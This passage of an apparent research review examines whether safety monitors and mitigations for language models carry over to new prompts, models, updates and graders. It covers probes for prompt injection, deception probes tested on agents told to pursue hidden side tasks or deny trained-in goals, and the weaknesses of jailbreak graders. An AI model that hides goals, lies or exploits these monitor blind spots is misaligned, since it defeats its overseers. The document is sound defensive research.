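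The fix with the largest loss deleted 16 directions in activation space that helped to identify datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the deleted directions therefore seem to help identify attacks as well. Fomin did not tune every fix exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

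Using sparse autoencoder features did not make probes reliable on new prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on these features had a leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for a probe on raw activations. On Gemma-3-27B, the sparse autoencoder probe did better, with an accuracy of 76% compared with 68% for the raw-activation probe. Interpretable features may still be specific to the training data.

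In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later achieved a modest improvement by adding a short instruction after each prompt that asked the model to classify it, then reading the activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests with 13 benchmarks and three models, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points, with the largest gains where the original probe was weakest. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B improved ranking about as much as asking whether the prompt was malicious. A developer would still have to set the threshold, because the instruction only improves ranking.

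The difficulty of the leave-one-dataset-out test depends on how varied the datasets are. If they all have short prompts, the test can't show whether a probe works on long ones. Fomin also warns that when the datasets were built the same way, the test understates how much performance a probe loses in deployment.

### Changing the training examples

Better training examples can remove some shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never requested. Developers usually train and test these probes by comparing the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same runs.

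The two kinds of moment differ in more than the injection. A classifier given only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts distinguished them with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore added harmless examples that matched the attacks in these respects. Some came from the same point in the same task, without the injection, and others put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The probe then flagged far fewer harmless cases in applications it had not seen in training. Across six models, the median share flagged fell from 70% to 6% for cases without an injection and from 94% to 10% for harmless notices that looked like attacks.

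In new applications, the new probe also detected fewer of the attacks that lacked the usual formatting (58%, compared with 95% for the standard probe). But it was better at ranking these attacks above injection-free cases, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. Its scores were lower overall in the new applications, so the old threshold of 0.5 was too high, as in the example where a new format lowered every score.

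These results look more encouraging than those from Fomin's seven fixes, probably because the researchers changed different things. Fomin worked with existing datasets, many of which had only one label. Kale and Vishwanath created harmless examples in the same setting as the attacks, so the setting no longer predicted the label. This is possible in a simulated environment where researchers can repeat a task without the attack, but harder with attacks collected from the internet.

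The number of examples seems to matter less than one might expect, at least when the prompts don't change. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam emails using one to ten spam examples. Adding 1,750 legitimate emails, instead of one per spam example, raised the AUC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. A similar change raised it by 0.055 on a test of honesty.

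The advantage of the extra negative examples did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages, where they raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points. The reliability claimed in the paper's title therefore applies to new examples of the same kind. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model.

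### Prompts from real users

Some developers set thresholds on real conversations so they don't have to guess what ordinary prompts look like. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of probes set to refuse 0.1% of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This gives a more realistic false-alarm rate, but the harmful prompts in such tests still usually come from benchmarks.

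*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested monitors on 647 harmful benchmark requests, each written in a blunt, a direct and an indirect wording with the same intent. With its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, a linear probe on Gemma-4-31B flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 43% of the indirect ones. Its AUC fell much less, from 1.00 to 0.91.

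The linear probe did worst on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the ones that matter most. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. The probe flagged 67% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, but only 21% of those that Gemma answered. An attention probe did about as badly, flagging 71% and 22%. Classifiers that read only the text also flagged a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered, so the problem is not limited to probes.

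Flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm. The linear probe flags 43% of indirect requests, but blocking every flagged request would lower the share that the model answers by only 11 percentage points, from 53% to about 42%. To learn a probe's effect in a new setting, developers therefore need to measure how the model behaves there without the probe, as well as how often the probe flags requests.

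### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

A deception probe has to work across many situations because a model can mislead someone about almost anything. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, including direct lies, deception games and false accounts of earlier actions. The context in each transcript showed whether the final statement was false.

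The researchers then tested the probes on agents they had instructed to pursue a hidden side task during ordinary work. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 in one test environment and 0.980 in another. In the first environment, results kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. Probes on the smallest models did far worse.

The probes also detected some lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript, such as false denials of a goal the researchers had trained into the model. For five of the eight models trained this way, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997. The lowest was 0.63, though Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect this model did not believe it had the hidden goal when they asked.

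Besides using varied training data, the method often compares two probe scores, which may help it cope with new prompts. The researchers add a question, such as whether the model did anything the user did not ask for, and run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then subtract one score from the other. If an unfamiliar context raises both scores equally, the difference stays the same.

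*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a much less successful case. Its detector separated truthful responses from deceptive ones with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 when the deceptive responses came from a model instructed to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when they came without such an instruction. The detector may have learned to recognise signs that the model had been told to deceive.

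The agents with side tasks in *Telling FIBS* had instructions too, so that test doesn't settle whether the probes would detect spontaneous deception. In a more relevant test from the same paper, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects, on which these models sometimes make false statements without being instructed to. The probes' AUC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The wider range of training data may explain the better result, but the two studies also differ in their models, probes and kinds of falsehood.

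### Why a high AUC can hide a useless threshold

AUC averages a probe's detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it, so a probe could detect nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate and still have an AUC of almost 0.99.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case in agents doing everyday tasks in simulated applications. A probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it detected only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false claim. At 2% it detected 21, and at 5% it detected all 37.

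Even the 5% threshold may be impractical, because the false-alarm rate applies to each turn and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest 16-turn run would have a 56% chance of setting off at least one. At 1% per turn, the chance would be 15%.

The AUCs in *Telling FIBS* are evidence that the ranking carried over, but the detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate don't show whether a threshold would carry over. The researchers set the threshold on the test data, while a developer would have to set it before seeing the new cases.

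In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds in advance for probes that predicted whether an agent would follow an injected instruction. At the threshold intended for 5% false alarms, one probe detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, despite an AUC of 0.92. Two other monitors, one of which combined activations with the visible text, had thresholds intended for at most 10% false alarms but flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases with a safe attempt.

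Gao calculated that there would be only about a 0.2% chance of an error as large as the observed 18.7% if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. Both sets came from the AgentDojo benchmark but involved different tasks. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts, and one false alarm was enough to count against the monitor, which is a stricter standard than judging each attempt separately.

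How many harmless cases a developer needs for a reliable threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of those cases came from the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of all harmless cases, which happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the developer needs

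$$m \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Setting a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 harmless cases. A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. In another of Gao's tests, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, but Gao had only 23 harmless cases for setting a threshold. Gao did not set one because even a 10% limit requires 29.

The guarantee applies only to cases from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. A developer who moves a probe to a new application and wants at most 1% false alarms there needs about 300 harmless cases from that application. The developer also needs harmful examples to find out how many harmful cases the probe will miss.

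## Does a mitigation developed on one model work on another?

So far the prompts have changed while the model has stayed the same. When researchers report that a mitigation also works on other models, they may mean any of three things. Repeating the whole procedure on a new model may produce a benefit again. A particular steering vector or probe may work on the new model, either unchanged or after translation into that model's activations. Or the effect may be equally large on both models.

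Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others. Karvonen and Marks computed new directions for each of four models, and on average their edit left little hiring bias in any of them. This shows that the method worked across those models, but not that one model's direction for race would work in another. The edit also reduced bias by different amounts, because some models had much less to remove than others.

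A new model changes the steps between prompt and response, so results on the old model do not establish any of the three claims for the new one, and each claim needs its own test.

### A recipe that suited one family of models

DoLa is a method for making a model's answers more factual. Chuang and colleagues introduced it with results on the first generation of Llama models. It relies on the fact that anyone with access to a model's activations can apply the model's final step early, at any layer, and get a provisional prediction of the next word. DoLa compares the final prediction with the one from an earlier layer and favours the words whose probability has risen most:

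$$\text{score} = \log \frac{q_{\text{final}}}{q_{\text{early}}}.$$

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. Its final layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.4 and Canberra 0.3, so it would normally answer Sydney. At an earlier layer, Sydney had 0.2 and Canberra 0.05. DoLa picks Canberra because its probability has grown sixfold, while Sydney's has only doubled.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and FACTOR, in which the model chooses the correct continuation of a news text. The table gives the percentage of correct choices without and with DoLa.

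| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Llama 7B, from the model family DoLa was developed on, gained 5 or 6 points on both tests. Pythia gained 3 points on one test and lost 3 on the other, and no other model gained more than a point on either. These results use the best settings that Da Silva and colleagues found for each model, so the comparison favours DoLa.

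Part of the original gain came from a scoring mistake. Chuang and colleagues had reported that Llama 7B rose from 41% to 64% on a second TruthfulQA measure, which reflects how much probability the model gives to true answers. With the scores correctly converted into probabilities, the model reached 52%.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of true and false answers through the layers and found that both stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. In the example, if Sydney and Canberra both had a probability of 0.001 at the earlier layer, their probabilities would grow 400-fold and 300-fold, and DoLa would pick Sydney, as the model would have without it. This would explain why so many rows in the table show no change.

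A developer could check for this pattern before using DoLa on a new model, but probably couldn't predict it from the model's specifications. Da Silva and colleagues found no consistent link between the failures and features such as the number of layers or vocabulary size.

Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors and task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families. Both methods involve running a model on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms or naming capitals, and building a vector from the resulting activations. Inserting that vector into a prompt without examples should make the model do the task. They counted how often this recovered at least 90% of the accuracy the same model had with five worked examples. Function vectors with the original settings did so in 20% of model-task combinations, and task vectors in 35%.

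When the researchers searched for better settings for each model and task, the figure for function vectors rose to 52%. So whether a method carries over depends on whether it includes repeating the search for settings or only copying the published ones. The best layer varied widely, and in one Mistral model the vector for naming capitals did nothing until it combined 128 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). The original settings for a model of that size used 2 or 16.

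None of these vectors is a safety mitigation, but a safety edit is also applied at a particular layer and strength, and someone who copies both settings to a new model may be testing a worse version of the edit.

### Translating activations

Refitting a vector or probe requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be rare in a well-behaved model. Translating the vector or probe from the original model can avoid the need for these examples. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's if both models had similar training data and split text into tokens in the same way.

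To fit such a map, a researcher runs the same texts through both models and records a pair of activations for each, $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$. The researcher then looks for the matrix $M$ and offset $p$ that make the average of

$$\lVert M h_{\text{old}} + p - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

as small as possible. The two models can have activations of different lengths. For Gemma-2 2B and 9B, $M$ turns 2,304 numbers into 3,584.

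A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels:

$$(M h_1 + p) - (M h_2 + p) = M(h_1 - h_2).$$

The translated steering vector is therefore $Mv$. A probe needs a map in the opposite direction, because it has to read the new model's activations as if they came from the old one. If $N$ and $q$ are the matrix and offset of that map, the probe's score becomes

$$\langle w, N h + q\rangle + c = \langle N^{\top} w, h\rangle + \text{constant},$$

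which is just another linear probe with different weights.

The map is most reliable for concepts that vary across the texts used to fit it. If none of those texts contains a harmful request, applying the map to a direction for harm is extrapolation, much like reweighting a benchmark to cover a type of prompt it doesn't contain.

Bello and colleagues translated steering vectors from Gemma-2 2B to 9B and tested them on the multiple-choice questions that Tan and colleagues had used. For most traits, the translated vectors changed the larger model's answers in nearly the same way as vectors computed on that model. This is good evidence that the vectors can be translated, but only weak evidence that steering works as a mitigation. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors push many individual answers the wrong way, and accurately translated vectors would presumably do the same.

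Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues studied the same problem independently in 2025. They had mixed or negative results with linear maps and mainly used a small neural network instead. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group fitted its map on the same data that produced the steering vectors, while Bello's group used millions of tokens of general text. Neither study shows whether that difference explains the results.

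Fitting a map takes less computation if it doesn't require running text through the models. Every language model has a table with one vector per token, which it uses to turn its last activation into a prediction. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between two models' tables and used it to move steering vectors between models of different sizes in the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. They also found that models within most families arrange their tokens similarly relative to one another, but that Gemma 2 models do not, which would have been a warning against using this method there. Bello's group did succeed with Gemma 2, so a poor match between tables doesn't rule out translation by other means.

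The researcher also has to decide which layers correspond. Most earlier work paired layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network to learn the correspondence for 42 pairings of seven models. Each layer of one model matched a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and limiting each layer to one counterpart made the translation worse. Steering vectors and probes for false answers both transferred better with the learned correspondence than with fixed pairs.

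Translation has even worked between a language model and image generators. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe scene descriptions, then fitted the map using only harmless prompts. The translated direction reduced unsafe images about as well as directions computed on the image generators with unsafe data, with a similar loss of image quality. However, the researchers applied the direction in the part of each generator that processes the text prompt, which is itself a Qwen model in two of the four generators, so the systems are less different than they sound.

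### Fewer unsafe tool calls in larger models

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) translated an edit meant to prevent harmful actions. Their scenarios give a model access to office software and a harmful request, such as excluding job candidates who attended public schools. They counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a valid tool call that would advance the request, even if the accompanying text was a refusal.

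The researchers had each model answer 35 scenarios four times in each of five languages. If $z_i$ is the share of unsafe responses to prompt $i$ and $\bar z$ is the average share, the direction for one language is proportional to

$$\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)\,h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation just before the model responds. Prompts that often led to unsafe calls get positive weights, and the rest get negative ones. The researchers added up the directions for the five languages and pushed activations the opposite way.

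They used 16 other scenarios to choose the layer and a further 17 to choose the strength, allowing only strengths that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by at most 5 points. The final test had 40 scenarios and 800 responses per condition. For the larger models, they fitted a linear map on 1,024 harmless prompts and used it to translate the smaller model's direction.

| Model | Origin of the direction | Unsafe responses without → with edit | Effect, in points | Change on legitimate tasks |
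|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | Same model | 20.6% → 14.6% | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| Ministral-3 14B | Ministral-3 8B | 18.6% → 10.9% | −7.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Same model | 69.5% → 42.8% | −26.5 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Llama-3.1 8B | 48.4% → 13.0% | −35.2 | 0.0 |

(Some effects differ slightly from the subtraction because they leave out pairs of responses where a label was missing.)

The translated directions worked, but the size of their effect varied across models in both absolute and relative terms. The edit removed 38% of unsafe responses in the smaller Llama model, 73% in the larger one, and 29% and 41% in the two Ministral models. The third family, Qwen3.5, made no relevant tool calls on the prompts used to choose the edit's strength, so the researchers had nothing to reduce and selected no edit.

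Even with translation, the researchers still had to test on the larger models to choose the layer and strength. Their rule for selecting strength gave the same value for both Llama models, but a value four times as high for the larger Ministral model as for the smaller one.

Directions computed on the larger models themselves reduced unsafe responses by 2.8 points in Ministral and 29.9 in Llama, less than the translated directions did. For Ministral, the smaller reduction was due to the strength chosen. At the same strength as the translated direction, Ministral's own direction reduced unsafe responses by 10.5 points but lowered the score on legitimate tasks by 3.4 points. Translating a direction is therefore a reasonable substitute for refitting it, though not clearly better.

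The map's accuracy on harmless prompts was a poor predictor of how well the mitigation transferred. Llama's map had a normalised prediction error of 0.60, compared with 0.25 for Ministral's, and the components used for the translation captured only 42% of the squared length of Llama's direction. Yet unsafe responses fell much more in Llama, which also had more of them to begin with.

Random control directions changed the rate of unsafe responses by at most 1.6 points in the larger models. But in Llama 70B, a control direction computed after shuffling the labels between groups of scenarios still reduced the rate by 17.6 points, half the main effect. Another, based on how often the model called any tool at all, reduced it by 28.4 points. Some of the main edit's benefit may therefore come from making the model less inclined to call tools when it gets requests like these, whether or not it recognises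 the harm. The edit did not change the model's accuracy on legitimate tasks, which suggests that it did not stop the model using tools in general.

### Compressed copies and other languages

Bonás and colleagues tested a transfer across numerical precision, using a compressed copy of each model that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They labelled the compressed copy's responses as safe or unsafe, combined those labels with the original model's activations, and applied the resulting direction to the original. The reductions were 5.6 points in Ministral 8B and 25.1 in Llama 8B, close to those in the table, although Ministral's confidence interval reached zero after correction for multiple comparisons. A compressed copy can thus supply examples when the original rarely gives unsafe responses. The experiment doesn't show whether an edit still works after a company compresses the edited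 model.

The researchers also tested the directions based on the compressed copies' labels on a different benchmark, SODA. In SODA, tools run in simulated environments and the model sees the results. The share of runs with a harmful action fell from 59.5% to 41.5% in Llama 8B, but Ministral 8B showed no clear reduction.

To test transfer across languages, researchers computed a separate direction from each of Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and tried it in the other four. Unsafe responses fell in at least 19 of the 20 combinations in both Ministral 8B and Llama 8B. In Ministral, the average reduction was about 5 points whether or not the languages matched. In Llama, it was 44 points in the language the direction came from and 20 in the others.

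The results behind that average varied widely between languages. Llama's Spanish direction reduced unsafe responses to Portuguese prompts by 48 points. On Hindi prompts, directions from other languages reduced unsafe responses by only 5 points, compared with 40 for the Hindi direction. A company that tested the edit only in two closely related languages would have been misled about how well it transfers to others.

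No Arabic data was used to build or tune the edit. Llama 8B's rate of unsafe responses to Arabic prompts fell by 26 percentage points with the five-language direction and by 22 with the version based on the compressed copy's labels. The Arabic test had only 11 scenarios and 44 responses per condition, so the confidence intervals are wide. The first runs from a 53-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase, and the second from a 44-point reduction to a 2.6-point reduction. Without the edit, Ministral gave unsafe responses to 3 of 44 Arabic prompts, too few to show an effect. The legitimate tasks were all in English, so it is unknown whether the edit makes the models less useful in the other languages.

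### Three graders, one edit

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, supplied the labels for these results. Bonás and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 grade all 952 responses from Llama 70B that contained a candidate tool call. Claude and Grok disagreed on 59% of them. The last column of this table is calculated from the two before it:

| Grader | Unsafe without edit | Unsafe with edit | Effect, in points | Share removed |
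|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 53.6% | 15.0% | −38.6 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.2 | 73% |
| Grok | 18.3% | 5.9% | −12.4 | 68% |

The edit's effect in percentage points is three times as large when Claude grades the responses as when Grok does. But the share of unsafe responses that the edit removed is nearly the same with either grader. Grok apparently applied a narrower definition of harm to responses both with and without the edit, which lowered both unsafe rates by a similar factor.

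This agreement may not extend to other models. In a smaller audit of Llama 8B's responses, Grok gave the larger reduction, 24 points compared with 13 for Claude. Every reduction across the four models in that audit kept its direction under all three graders. No person checked any of the labels, so a mistake common to all three graders would have gone unnoticed.

### When the same model gets an update

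Companies change a model far more often than they replace it. They compress it to save money, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or install the developer's next release, but they may not update the probe that monitors it.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of model update. After compression, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases and never dropped below 0.70. After fine-tuning, it fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, or 54% when the fine-tuning started from a compressed model.

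The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, a fall of that size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Some of the fine-tuning dealt specifically with personal information, which may partly explain the 57% figure.

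New probes trained on the updated model typically regained 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant direction rather than erased it. Duan could also repair the old probes without labels by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This fixed all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost AUC.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much better results after much heavier training of the models. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. On the original set of prompts, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

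The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in these successors. A probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction. Even after a turn of 35 degrees, $\cos 35^\circ$, or about 82%, of the distance between the two groups still lies along the old direction, so the probe's ranking of prompts can survive.

One likely reason so many of Duan's probes failed is that Duan counted probes at six fixed layers, including layers a developer might never choose, while Tsatsos selected the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate. Duan's probes also read a single token, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time.

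After a model is updated, a probe can rank prompts as well as before but raise far more or far fewer false alarms at its old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied 16 public model updates, testing some on two datasets for a total of 18 cases. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in another.

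When Mistral 7B went from base model to chat model, the probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%. From the first version of the chat model to the second, false alarms almost vanished, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC slipped only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a company that checked only the AUC after this update would have missed the drop in detection.

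The false-alarm rate at least doubled in nine of the ten cases that started from a base model, but in only one of the eight that started from a model with some instruction training. Shire and Kim describe a separate study of OLMo-3 and Apertus models in which updates to base models also moved the threshold more. The prompt format also differed between most cases in the two groups, so the type of update may not be the only cause.

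After an update, a developer can correct the false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, as with a new prompt format. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair, 1,000 such prompts were enough to bring the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Repairing the activations with a map, as Duan did, does not replace this step. In Shire and Kim's tests, it preserved the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target.

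There is less evidence on whether steering vectors and sparse autoencoders still work after a model is updated. Poppi and colleagues cite work by Stolfo and colleagues in which steering vectors from instruction-trained models also worked on the related base models. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues in which a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral 7B reconstructed the chat model's activations almost as well as one trained on the chat model. However, the same approach worked poorly for the first version of Gemma 2B.

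An update can also change the behaviour a monitor is meant to catch. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a probe's AUC held up after compression, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests. A developer therefore has to test the model's responses as well as the probe after an update.

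## Does the result survive a change of grader?

A reported rate of harmful answers is the rate at which a particular grader labeled answers harmful. An evaluator who has stored a model's responses can score them again with another grader, but if the two graders disagree, someone has to check which is more accurate. Grading errors that are equally common with and without a mitigation make its effect look smaller. If the mitigation changes how often the grader is wrong, the measured effect can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

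### How grader errors shrink an effect

A grader's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its specificity, $c$, is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. If the true rate of harmful answers is $\theta$, the grader will report a rate of

$$m = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta) = (s+c-1)\,\theta + (1-c).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this formula for graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and it works the same way for harm. Write $\theta_0$ for the true rate without the mitigation and $\theta_1$ for the rate with it. The term $1-c$ appears in both measured rates, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts them:

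$$m_1 - m_0 = (s+c-1)(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

If a mitigation lowers the true rate from 30% to 10%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would measure a drop from 30.5% to 13.5%, which is 17 points instead of 20. A grader with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity would measure a drop of only 4 points.

Grader errors also distort relative reductions. The mitigation removed 67% of harmful answers, but the measured rate fell by only 56%, because false alarms inflate the rates both before and after the mitigation. The distortion is much larger when harm is rare. If a mitigation halves a true rate of 1%, the rate measured by the same grader falls from 5.9% to 5.4%, a relative reduction of about 7%. A grader that misses some harm but raises no false alarms would leave the relative reduction unchanged. This may be why Claude and Grok gave nearly the same figure for the share of unsafe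 responses that the edit in *PRISM* removed from Llama 70B.

An evaluator who knows $s$ and $c$ can undo the distortion by solving for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

To estimate both error rates, the evaluator needs people to label a sample of answers. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that reports a rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, no matter how many others the grader scores. A poor grader requires far more labels, because dividing by $s+c-1$ also magnifies the uncertainty, fivefold when $s+c-1$ is 0.2.

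### When the mitigation changes the errors

Suppose a mitigation makes a model add caveats to its answers without making them less harmful. Because of the caveats, the grader catches 60% of harmful answers instead of 90%, while still wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. The true rate of harmful answers stays at 30%, but the measured rate falls from 30.5% to 21.5%, so the mitigation appears to have cut harm by 9 points.

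With subscripts 0 and 1 for the mitigation off and on, the general formula is

$$m_1 - m_0 = \underbrace{(s_0+c_0-1)(\theta_1-\theta_0)}_{\text{real effect, shrunk}} + \underbrace{(s_1-s_0)\,\theta_1 - (c_1-c_0)(1-\theta_1)}_{\text{change in the grader's errors}}.$$

Even a small change in specificity can matter, since most answers are usually harmless. The mitigation in the earlier example, which lowers harm from 30% to 10%, might also lead the model to discuss dangers at length when it declines. If this lowers the grader's specificity from 95% to 85%, the measured benefit shrinks from 17 points to 8.

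Style alone can cause shifts of this size. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had another language model rewrite them in different styles. A person labelled the versions rewritten as stories, and every label matched the original answer's label. The HarmBench benchmark's grader missed 12% of the harmful originals but 36% of the harmful stories.

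The table shows what each of four graders would have reported, calculated from the published error rates. The true rate is 50% throughout, so the last column should contain only zeros.

| Grader | Rated harmful, original | Rated harmful, as stories | Apparent effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55% | 39% | −16 |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 17% | −13 |
| WildGuard | 55% | 47% | −8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 58% | +4 |

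A mitigation that only made a model tell stories would have appeared to help a lot under the first grader and to do slight harm under the last. Rewriting the answers as bulleted lists changed each grader's rate by no more than 4 points.

A comparison can also reverse when a grader's error rates differ between the models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5 points behind. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The first grader's $s+c-1$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

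Correcting the scores with one shared set of human labels made the estimates worse, moving them to −33 and −22 points. Fiedler got the direction of the difference right by using separate labels for each model and a method that starts from the human-labelled average and uses the grader's scores only to refine it. The estimates were then about +15 and +14, still roughly three times the true difference.

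Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing the safety of one model with a mitigation on and off. An evaluator therefore needs human labels from both conditions.

### How reliable are language-model graders?

In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark and grader for attacks that try to get past a model's safety training. Earlier graders exaggerated the success of such attacks by counting answers that sounded compliant but were useless to an attacker. StrongREJECT agreed with human judgements better than the earlier graders did, but later researchers found that it also had many false alarms.

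*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of five attacks on four open models. People labelled more than 6,000 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged and rated many of them harmless. The researchers then gave four other graders a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the graders were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC of one grader, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

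These numbers probably make the graders look worse than they are in ordinary use. The sample included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it contained few of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. The human labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when its instructions would have failed in practice. A grader that required usable instructions would have scored lower because it defined harm differently.

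*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial and open models as graders by altering answers in ways that should not affect a grade. On answers to HarmBench requests, the graders gave the expected verdict 50% to 62% of the time after changes to blank lines, spaces or indentation, 72% after paraphrasing and 77% after lengthening. By contrast, on FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, they gave the expected verdict more often after layout changes (73% to 83%) than after paraphrasing (58%).

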